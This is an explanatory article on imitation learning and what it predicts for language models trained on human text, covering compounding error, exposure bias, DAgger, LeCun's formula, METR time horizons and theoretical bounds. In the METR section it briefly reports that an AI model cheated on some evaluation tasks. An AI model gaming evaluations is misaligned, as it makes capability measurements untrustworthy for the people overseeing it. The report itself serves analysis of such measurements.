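# Known failures of imitation learning and what they predict for language models trained on human text

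## In what sense is pretraining a language model imitation learning?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, most people can show a robot arm how to pick up a cup, but hardly anyone can write a formula that scores how good a grasp is. The training of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, begins with *pretraining*. In this stage, a computer works through an enormous quantity of human writing and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each *token* (a word or fragment of a word) that comes next.

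Mathematically, pretraining is a case of behavior cloning, the simplest method in imitation learning. Behavior cloning has long been known to fail in robots and self-driving cars, and several of those failures have precise explanations. If the explanations also apply to text, language models should differ in predictable ways from the people whose writing they learned from.

### A car, a camera and a driver

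Suppose a camera records the view from a car while a person drives, and a logger records the driver's steering, accelerating and braking. At each step of the trip, the *state* is the situation as the learner receives it, here the camera image, and the *action* is what the driver does. The number of steps is the *horizon*, H. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Some policy describes how the person drives, and the aim is to learn one that behaves like it.

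The driver is called the *expert*, a slightly misleading term. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the expert as an arbitrary policy and stresses that it need not be optimal. A driver who brakes late and ignores his mirrors is an expert in this sense, and a perfect imitator would do the same.

*Behavior cloning* treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem, with the image as input and the driver's recorded action as the right answer. In the most basic version that Foster and colleagues describe, training picks the policy that disagrees with the recorded actions at the fewest steps. The learner is not rewarded for arriving safely, never drives during training, and has no way to get the driver's action for situations missing from the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to work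 by Widrow and Smith in 1964, and *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) still calls it foundational for large-scale robot control.

### From driving to text

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) formally translates imitation learning into text as follows.

| Term | Driving | Pretraining on text |
|---|---|---|
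| Expert | The human driver | The human writers |
| State | The camera image at that moment | All the text so far |
| Action | Steering, accelerating, braking | The next token |
| Transition | The car moves and the camera records a new image | The token joins the end of the text |
| Horizon (H) | Steps in the trip | Tokens in the text |
| Policy | Probability of each control action, given the image | Probability of each next token, given the text so far |

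Now for the training objective. Let a₁, a₂, …, a_H be the tokens of one human-written text, and let s₁, s₂, …, s_H be the states in which they occur, so that each state consists of the tokens before it. The *log loss* of a policy π on this text is

L(π) = −log π(a₁ | s₁) − log π(a₂ | s₂) − … − log π(a_H | s_H).

Pretraining looks for the policy that minimizes the sum of these losses over all the training texts. If s is a camera image and a is the driver's action, this is exactly the objective of behavior cloning with the log loss. Pretraining is imitation learning in this sense, and Rohatgi and colleagues accordingly treat next-token prediction as a special case of behavior cloning.

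Using log loss rather than a count of disagreements matters for text because people continue the same sentence in different ways. Suppose seven in ten writers follow a phrase with "rain" and three with "snow". A policy that minimizes disagreements always produces "rain", while one that minimizes log loss gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 and "snow" 0.3. Log loss therefore trains the model to match the full distribution of human choices, including unusual ones and mistakes.

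The losses on individual tokens also add up to the loss on the whole text. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 (in natural logarithms), for a total of 2.30. The product of the three probabilities is 0.1, and minus the logarithm of 0.1 is also 2.30. Since the product of the next-token probabilities is the probability of the text, a model that learns one token at a time is also fitting a distribution over complete texts.

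Text generation differs from driving in some ways. Tokens come from a finite list, so a model can match the writer's choice exactly, whereas a steering angle is continuous and a learner can only approximate it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, give the same translation as the table and argue that this difference greatly affects how errors grow. The transition is also simpler in text, because appending a token involves no physics.

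In pretraining, the expert being imitated is millions of people with different knowledge and purposes, so the policy that best fits the corpus has to infer from the text so far what kind of writer produced it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that accurate prediction requires a model to simulate the characters who appear in text, both real people and fictional ones. Writers also make slips and typos. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this as a noisy expert, who usually follows a clean policy but, with some probability η at each step, draws the action from a noise distribution instead. The pretraining loss rewards a model for reproducing this noise, though its users may well prefer that it didn't.

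### Predicting a text and continuing one

During training, every prediction starts from the true preceding text. If the text is "The match ended two goals to one" and the model puts most of its probability on "three" after "ended", it incurs a loss, but the next prediction still starts from "The match ended two". This practice is called *teacher forcing*. When the finished model generates text, it adds each token it samples to the context and predicts the next one from there. If it samples "three" after "ended", it continues from "The match ended three", and that score influences the rest of the report.

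Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, define these two modes separately because they think debates about language models conflate them. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the mismatch between the modes *exposure bias*. The model is trained only on contexts that people wrote, but in use it continues contexts that it wrote itself.

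Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a model is trained and how it generates text, and it need not do any harm. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if the next-token probabilities are exactly right, sampling from them one token at a time reproduces the human distribution exactly, so the text the model conditions on is statistically the same as human text. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as a failure of generalization, since a model with enough capacity could match its training distribution under teacher forcing alone. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the same mismatch as an imitation learning problem and finds that in practice errors do accumulate and make the generated text worse. These positions are compatible, because the harm depends on how far a real model's probabilities are from exact.

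The two modes also differ in a way that remains even when the model's probabilities are exact. A sentence somebody else wrote carries information about what that person knew. If a reporter writes that the match ended two to one, a reader can infer something about the match, but if a model samples the same sentence, nobody can infer anything about the match beyond what was already in the context. Yet the model makes its next prediction from the same conditional probability in both cases, as if a reporter had written the words.

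### Three failures with different causes

*Compounding error* comes from imperfect learning. A slightly wrong steering command takes the car to a part of the road that the recordings do not cover, where the cloned policy is more likely to make another mistake.

*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on the wrong cue among those it receives. In the standard example, from de Haan and colleagues, the camera of a driving network shows the dashboard as well as the road, and the network learns to brake when the brake light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

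*Self-delusion* arises when the cause of the expert's action, a *hidden variable* θ, is missing from the learner's input. The learner then treats its own actions as evidence about θ, as though an expert who knew θ had chosen them.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates self-delusion with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on records of these choices, but without the expert's knowledge of the location, picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it holds the prize.

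These causes of failure need different remedies. Better learning reduces compounding error at its source. In the dashboard case, the learner already has the cue it needs (the pedestrian in front of the car), and de Haan and colleagues describe a network that drives well once the dashboard is masked, even though it then has less information. Neither remedy helps in the box case, and more recordings of the same kind would only give the learner more evidence that people who open boxes find prizes.

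Causal confusion and compounding error are easier to tell apart by their causes than by their symptoms, however. A policy that depends on the brake light does little harm while a human is driving, because the light and the braking occur together in the recordings. It fails once it controls the car, because the light then comes on only when the policy itself brakes. Both failures cause harm when the learner moves from the expert's situations to its own, so an engineer could not tell from a crash alone which one was responsible.

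### Three ways to diverge from the writers

Whether these failures make a model "diverge from its writers" depends on what one compares, and there are at least three reasonable standards.

One can compare the *distribution of text*. A model meets this standard if its texts have the same statistics as human texts, including typos and errors. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. Rohatgi and colleagues use a fact that makes this standard look very powerful. For any rule that scores texts between 0 and 1, the model's average score can fall below the human average by at most the total variation distance, and some rule reaches that limit. If the distance is 0.03, the model can be at most 0.03 worse on coherence, the validity of its proofs, or anything else that one can judge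 from the text.

The last condition matters a lot because the truth of what a text asserts depends on the world as well as the text, so it usually cannot be judged from the text alone. A reporter's score for a match is correct because the reporter watched it, while a model's score is correct only to the extent that the context contains the result. Over many matches, the reporter's scores and the model's can have the same distribution but differ in how often they are correct for the match being described.

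*Success when the world responds* is a separate matter. Here the model's output has consequences, and part of what follows comes from outside the model, such as a user's reply, the output of a program, or the contents of a box.

The example of the prize and the frog shows that a model can match the distribution of the expert's records exactly and still be less accurate and less successful than the expert. Suppose half the expert's records read "opened box 1, found the prize" and the other half read "opened box 2, found the prize". A model that has learned the records exactly, and that writes both the action and the result itself, produces the same two sentences in the same proportions, so its total variation distance from the expert is zero. If there are real boxes, what the model writes about them is true half the time, and somebody who opens the box it names finds the prize half the time.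 The expert's records are always true, and the expert finds the prize every time.

When errors compound, a model can drift into contexts no human would write. Its text then departs from the distribution of human text, even if every statement in it is true. A model can also depart from that distribution by writing better than the people it learned from. If it corrected every typo and factual error, its text would be more accurate but less like theirs. Developers try to bring about something like this after pretraining.

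### Base models and assistants

A *base model* has been pretrained but not trained further to act as an assistant. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining from "mid-training" and "post-training", the later stages that adapt a next-token predictor to useful tasks. The assistants most people use have been through those later stages, and Anthropic reports that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025.

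Part of post-training is also behavior cloning, on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of demonstrations. Other parts train the model on text it generated, with feedback from a teacher model or a reward. This *on-policy training* removes some of the mismatch that defines exposure bias, so an assistant that recovers well from its own mistakes is weak evidence about what pretraining alone produces.

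Post-training itself also makes models behave less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected about 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychological experiments and measured how much probability various models assigned to each person's responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

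The gap is much larger in written style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained counterparts continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also reports that base models produced more diverse replies to the same Reddit conversation than instruction-tuned models did.

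The 9.2% figure probably makes base-model output look closer to human writing than it is. Anand and colleagues discarded degenerate base continuations before the comparison, and repetitive or incoherent text is what we would expect if errors compound. Their result is good evidence that post-training creates a recognizable style, but it does little to show that unfiltered base-model output is close to human writing.

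Most recent experiments still use models trained further after pretraining. Binz and colleagues note this about research that substitutes models for human participants, and attribute it to these models being accessible and easy to prompt. Work on errors also tends to use them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context, and that the effect is weaker in models that reason at length before answering. The first finding looks like compounding error inherited from pretraining. The second suggests that later training can change the effect, so we can't infer its size in the base model from its size in an assistant.

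## Why were small errors expected to grow with length?

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the performance gap between a policy and the human it imitates can grow with the square of the number of steps, because a mistake changes the situations the policy meets afterwards. For example, a cloned driving policy that disagrees with the human driver at one step in a thousand of the recordings would average a tenth of a mistake on a 100-step trip if its error rate stayed the same, but it can make far more. Similar reasoning later became a popular argument that language models could never write long, correct answers.

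### The quadratic bound

Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. An engineer can estimate ε from recordings held back from training. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of following a policy π for H steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Write π* for the expert's policy and π̂ for the clone's, and assume for simplicity that the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

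As long as the clone has matched the expert at every step, it is in a situation that the expert would also have reached, and the measured error rate applies. The probability that it has left this path by any given step is at most the sum of the error probabilities at all the steps, which is εH. Once it has left, the recordings contain no information about what it will do, so in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εH per step, and there are H steps:

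J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + εH².

One factor of H is the number of chances to make an error, and the other is the number of steps a single error can ruin. With ε = 0.001 at every step, the average number of lost steps is as follows.

| Horizon (H) | Immediate recovery | No recovery | Bound (εH²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Without recovery, doubling a short trip nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows on long trips because a policy can't lose more steps than the trip has. At 1,000 steps, the bound equals the trip's length, so it is no longer informative.

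The bound is about twice the no-recovery figure at 100 steps because it also covers errors that cluster at the start. A policy that errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards has an average error rate of 0.001 but loses 10 steps on average. So the bound is tight, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

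They also credit Kääriäinen with a 2006 example that is closer to text. A program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item (teacher forcing), then has to run on its own predictions. His formula gives 4.7 mistakes for ε = 0.001 and 100 steps. The formula describes a process in which every slip turns right into wrong or wrong into right, so a second slip can repair the first by accident. Such repairs evidently make little difference at this error rate.

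All of this describes only what can happen. A low error rate on the expert's states doesn't determine how the clone behaves in other states, and a network that generalizes well might behave sensibly there. Later work also found conditions under which the dependence on H disappears.

### Recoverability and DAgger

How much harm a mistake does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, which is small when recovery is easy.

 

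The number u is the most that a single action by the learner, in any state it reaches, can add to the total cost if the expert controls the rest of the episode. If a car drifts slightly toward the edge of its lane, the expert steers it back within a few steps, so u is small. If the car drives off a bridge, even the best driver can't bring it back, so u is close to H.

A small u does not guarantee that a behavior clone will recover from a mistake, because u describes what the expert could do afterward. The clone has to recover by itself in a state for which it has no examples. Careful drivers rarely drift, so their recordings contain few demonstrations of steering back. The clone's total loss can therefore grow as εH² even where the expert could recover at once.

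DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for collecting the missing examples:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behavior cloning.
2. The learner drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action he would have taken there.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
4. The second and third steps repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

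The expert can also share control in early rounds, since a poor policy reaches states that a better one will never visit. In practice, the simplest version, in which the learner has sole control from the second round on, often worked best.

The benefit comes from measuring ε on the states that the learner itself reaches. Imagine an episode that the learner drives from start to finish. Now let the expert take over for the last step, then for the last two, and so on until the expert drives the whole way. Each change replaces one of the learner's actions with the expert's. It matters only if the two actions differ, which happens with probability ε on average, and then it changes the cost by at most u. Adding up the H changes gives

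J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uεH.

For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the extra cost is at most 0.1 when u is 1, 0.5 when u is 5, and 10 when u is 100. The last value equals the bound for behavior cloning.

DAgger needs many rounds because the learner reaches different states whenever its policy changes. For a suitable class of loss functions, Ross and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uH. After that many rounds, at least one of the policies has an error rate, on the states it reaches itself, close to the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. That rate may be higher than the original ε, since one policy must now handle both the states the expert visits and those the learner reaches when it strays. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

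### From driving games to text

Ross and colleagues also applied DAgger to reading words letter by letter, where the guess for one letter affects the next. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues raised the concern that small errors would grow with length in text generated by recurrent networks, then the leading language models, which were trained by teacher forcing. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes some of the model's own tokens into the training contexts. Later that year, Ranzato and colleagues, who coined the term "exposure bias", trained models partly on scores for whole generated sequences.

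DAgger itself was hard to apply to pretraining because nobody can ask the people who wrote millions of web pages how they would have continued sentences they never wrote, the way one can ask a driver how he would steer out of a ditch.

### LeCun's formula

The best-known version of the argument for language models comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces it to a paper that LeCun published in 2022. If each token has a probability e of being an error that ruins the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

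P(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Setting P(n) to one half and solving for n gives the length at which half the answers fail:

n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − e)) ≈ 0.693 / e.

| Accuracy per token | Length at which half the answers fail | Correct answers at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 tokens | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 tokens | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 tokens | 90% |

If the error rate falls tenfold, answers can be about ten times as long with the same probability of success, but at any fixed error rate that probability still falls toward zero as answers get longer.

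LeCun's conclusion is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's. They give an upper bound on the expected cost, and a real learner's cost may be far lower. LeCun's formula gives an exact probability, which is correct only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent and no error is ever repaired.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant error rate. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all questions and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but about half of its 693-token answers are correct. The formula with e = 0.01 gives about one in a thousand correct.

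Recovery changes the result even more. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track slips off with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. The chance of being on track settles at r / (r + e) however long the text becomes, which is 91% when e = 0.01 and r = 0.1. Miranda expects recovery to matter most when a checker rejects invalid steps, as proof-checking software does, and proposes comparing the two formulas on measured success rates, but the post gives no results from such a comparison.

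Critics of LeCun also point to models that write out their reasoning. Such a model sometimes writes down a wrong intermediate answer and corrects it a few lines later, so its chance of a correct final answer can rise as the text gets longer. This is a good objection to the claim that errors can never be undone, but it doesn't show how well pretraining alone teaches recovery. The logic of DAgger suggests that recovery should depend on the kind of text. The internet contains many small grammatical slips followed by normal sentences, so a model has plenty of examples of carrying on after one. Scientists usually delete their false starts before publishing, so their papers contain few examples of an author finding a mistake in one paragraph and fixing it in the next.

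Small differences can also accumulate without making an answer wrong. Suppose the tokens a model samples have log-probabilities that are on average 0.01 higher under the model than under the human distribution. Over 1,000 tokens, the difference adds up to 10, so a typical sample is about 22,000 times more likely under the model. This makes long texts easier to tell apart from human writing.

### How long a task can models complete?

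In LeCun's formula, length is the number of tokens, but the best measurements are of task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The paper comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and, for Claude Opus 4.6, from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

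| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

If the risk of a fatal error were constant over a task, GPT-4 would have made one for every 5 minutes of human work, and Claude Opus 4.5, released about two years later, one for every 7.7 hours. So even if LeCun's formula were exact, the task length at which errors become a practical obstacle has been growing quickly.

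Success on long tasks can't refute the formula by itself, since a small enough e will fit any single horizon. But the required e can be implausibly small. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a task that it completes half the time, the formula allows only one error per 144,000 tokens. Agents probably make many errors and repair most of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical multi-hour task as repeated debugging, in which each fix reveals new problems, so recovery is a large part of the work. These agents have also had post-training and can run their code to check it, so their success is weak evidence about base models.

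The pattern of failures also conflicts with a constant error rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. At the time, it put the agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 2 hours 17 minutes. With a constant risk per minute, the agent would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on each of these tasks and would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 7% of them. Its success evidently depended much more on the task than on chance.

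Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model that completed 90% of 2-minute tasks would complete only about 21% of 30-minute ones. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, so length still matters, but the relationship is less simple than in LeCun's formula.

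The newest models are harder to measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

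METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The growth rate is also more certain than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how human completion times were treated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

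Horizons in ordinary work may be far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of this gap could come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length.

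Models also do worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The article attributes this weakness to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Another possible explanation is that errors of judgment are harder to recover from. An agent can tell from a failed test that something went wrong, but it may get no such signal for months after choosing a bad research question.

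## When does the growth of errors with length disappear?

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound gives the most damage a policy's errors can do at a given error rate. Foster and colleagues studied how many demonstrations a learner needs before it performs nearly as well as the expert. They proved that for behavior cloning with the log loss, this number need not depend on the length of the episode. Pretraining on human text meets some of the result's several conditions, but probably not the most important one, which is that the model must be able to reproduce the expert exactly.

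### Maximum likelihood over whole texts

The log loss on a text is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the policy with the lowest training loss makes the training texts as a whole most probable. Statisticians call choosing a policy this way *maximum likelihood estimation*, and they have long known how quickly its estimates approach the true distribution.

The natural measure of the remaining error is the *Hellinger distance*. Let P(x) be the probability that the expert produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that the model does. To get the squared distance, take the square roots of the two probabilities, square the difference between them, and add up the results over all possible texts:

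D²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

The value is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. The total variation distance is never larger than D, so if the Hellinger distance is small, the total variation distance is small.

Suppose writers choose "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30%, while the model chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.1, and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.011. Now suppose writers always choose "rain" and the model produces "snow" 1% of the time. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but the squared Hellinger distance is still about 0.010. So D² counts in full the probability the model gives to things the expert never does, while small errors in the probabilities of things the expert sometimes does add little.

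Suppose the learner chooses from a class of |Π| policies that includes the expert's, and trains on n texts. Foster and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(P, Q) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon H does not appear. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the expected total cost J then satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + 4R · D²(P, Q),

where R is the largest total cost an episode can have. If a grader marks each finished text once as right or wrong, R is 1 however long the text is. If every step can cost 1, R equals H.

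### Why the classical argument counts too much

Let p be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The clone does as well as the expert in episodes without a disagreement and at most R worse in the others, so its expected loss relative to the expert is at most pR. The value of p is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because both produce the same episode up to their first disagreement. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate p, even though they don't show what the clone does after a mistake.

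The classical argument bounds the expected loss by εH², where ε is the average error rate per step and H is the number of steps. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the loss is at most 1 per step, and the probability p that an episode contains any error is 0.01. The expected loss is then at most 10. The classical bound is also 10 if each bad episode contains a single error, because ε is then 0.00001. But if bad episodes have errors at every step, ε is 0.01 and the bound is 10,000, which is a thousand times too high.

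Each half of the classical argument gives a tight bound. In some learning problems ε is as large as the theory allows, and in others the loss reaches εH². But under the conditions of the new theorem, no problem reaches both bounds.

In the simplest case, where the expert is deterministic and training finds a policy that matches every recorded action, Foster and colleagues show that counting disagreements works as well as the log loss. The log loss helps when training stops a little short of the best policy. A shortfall in the average number of disagreements per step can reduce the total reward by RH times its size, while a shortfall in the log loss reduces it by only about R times its size. However, the log-loss shortfall is summed over the whole episode, so it may itself be larger for longer texts.

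### Shared parameters and unpredictable experts

The limit on the extra cost can still depend on the horizon H through log |Π|, which measures the size of the policy class. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the same weights at every position in a text, so log |Π| need not grow with H. A learner with a separate policy for each step would have H policies to learn, and log |Π| would grow in proportion to H. For a deterministic expert and a fixed number of demonstrations, the limit on the extra cost grows as follows.

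| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per episode (R = 1) | No growth | H |
| A cost at every step (R = H) | H | H² |

The familiar quadratic growth is in the last cell. Methods like DAgger, which use expert feedback on situations the learner has reached, can improve on behavior cloning when the parameters are separate. With shared parameters, no such method improves on behavior cloning across all problems.

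The guarantee is weaker for human writers because they aren't deterministic. If each text is scored once, as a whole, the loss still doesn't depend on the horizon, but halving the loss takes about four times as many texts, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

If every step carries a penalty, the number of texts needed can again grow as H². Suppose a writer's first choice is random and determines the penalty at every later step. A learner can estimate the odds of that choice from n texts to within about 1/√n, so its error in the total penalty can be about H/√n. Keeping that error constant as H grows takes about H² texts, even if the learner can query the writer. If no single choice has a large effect on the total, the number needed grows only as H.

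The theorem describes how error changes with length, but its numbers are of little use for judging a real language model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent 2 to the power of 16 billion policies, so log |Π| is about 11 billion. The bound on D² would fall below 1 only with more than 22 billion independent texts.

### Two games and a bracket language

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by having neural networks imitate other neural networks. They recorded n episodes of an expert network, trained a new network of the same design on the recordings, and repeated this for different episode lengths. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward was the same at every length.

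In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right by controlling its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots at enemies. As episode length increased from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between imitator and expert hardly changed in Walker2d. In BeamRider it shrank a little, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples. These conditions are favorable for the theory, because neither task gets harder with length and the expert always played its preferred action.

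The test closest to text gave a different result. A small GPT-2 model learned to imitate an expert network that completed strings made of three kinds of brackets, which had to be closed in the right order. A completed string scored 1 if valid and 0 otherwise. The paper's introduction describes performance as largely independent of H, but in the detailed results, for a fixed number of training strings, the imitator did worse as the strings got longer.

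Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Closing a longer string correctly requires a more complex policy, so the policy class has to grow with H. In support, they show that the expert's weights grew with H, while in a simple driving task both the weights and the errors grew much less. Weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity, so the explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, sharing parameters isn't enough to remove the effect of length in text, because longer texts may also require a more complex policy.

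### What a thousandth of a nat adds up to

The idea that a small error per token does no harm over a long text sounds wrong, and a short calculation shows how far it can be true. The *KL divergence* from the human distribution to the model's is the amount by which the model's average log loss exceeds the lowest loss that any model could have. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the excess for a whole text is the sum of the excesses at each token:

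KL(P ‖ Q) = k₁ + k₂ + … + k_H,

where k_h is the average excess loss at token h in human-written contexts. If every token has an excess of 0.001 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), a text of 1,000 tokens has an excess of 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), or about 0.71.

| Tokens | Total excess loss | Limit on total variation distance |
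|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 nats | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.1 nats | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1 nat | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 2 nats | 1 (no information) |

The limit grows with the square root of length, far more slowly than H². It also covers text the model writes itself, even though teacher forcing measures the loss only in human contexts. A low loss doesn't show how a model behaves in contexts no human would write, but it does limit how often the model reaches them, because it must first produce a token that is improbable in a human context.

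At 1,000 tokens, though, a limit of 0.71 is weak, and models with the same excess loss can behave very differently. Suppose one model is perfect except that at each step, with probability 0.001, it writes a token no human would write there. Its excess loss is about 0.001 nats per token, and 63% of its 1,000-token texts contain at least one such token. LeCun's formula gives the same percentage for an error rate of 0.001.

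Now suppose a text consists of 1,000 separate choices between "rain" and "snow", and a second model gives "rain" a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.70. Its excess loss is about 0.0009 nats per choice, almost the same as the first model's. The total variation distance is about 0.5, because someone who counts the words can often tell which texts came from the model. But a human might have written any word in those texts. An engineer who knew only the excess loss could not tell the two models apart.

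A guarantee without H requires the excess per token to fall as texts get longer. For the total excess to stay at 1 nat, the excess per token has to fall from 0.01 nats in 100-token texts to 0.001 nats in 1,000-token texts. This is reasonable if the model can match the expert, since longer texts give it more tokens from which to learn the same parameters. If something keeps the excess per token fixed, such as a network that is too small, the total grows with length. Foster and colleagues therefore expect that when errors do grow in language models, the cause is difficulty in learning the distribution (due to the architecture, the data or the optimization), not next-token prediction itself.

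### When no available model matches the expert

*Misspecification* means that no policy in the class can reproduce the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that minimizing the log loss can then select a poor policy. In their example, the best policy in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the expert, but training selects one whose distance is on the order of ε²H, capped at a constant. More data doesn't help, because the worse policy has a lower log loss even without sampling error.

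A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose one text in 1,000 is in an unusual format, and there are only two models to choose from. Model A is perfect on ordinary texts, but in the unusual ones it gives each token about a seventh of the probability it should. This adds 2 nats per token to its excess loss, or 2,000 nats for a text of 1,000 tokens, which averages to 2 nats per text over all texts. Model B handles both formats, but at each step it has a 0.0015 probability of writing something no human would. Its excess loss averages 1.5 nats per text.

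The log loss selects model B, even though 78% of B's texts contain nonsense and model A would have been indistinguishable from the writers in 99.9% of cases. The log loss penalizes A heavily for a rare kind of text, and the penalty grows with every token, whereas the Hellinger distance counts each text at most in proportion to how often it occurs.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that this is close to the worst case for the log loss. If every policy in the class gives each action at least 1/W of the expert's probability, the error increases by at most a factor of about H log W, for a fixed chance of failure. The growth disappears if the best policy is close to the expert in a stricter sense (the χ² divergence), which rules out policies that give some of the expert's texts almost no probability. Model A does not meet this condition, so the kind of misspecification matters as well as the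 amount.

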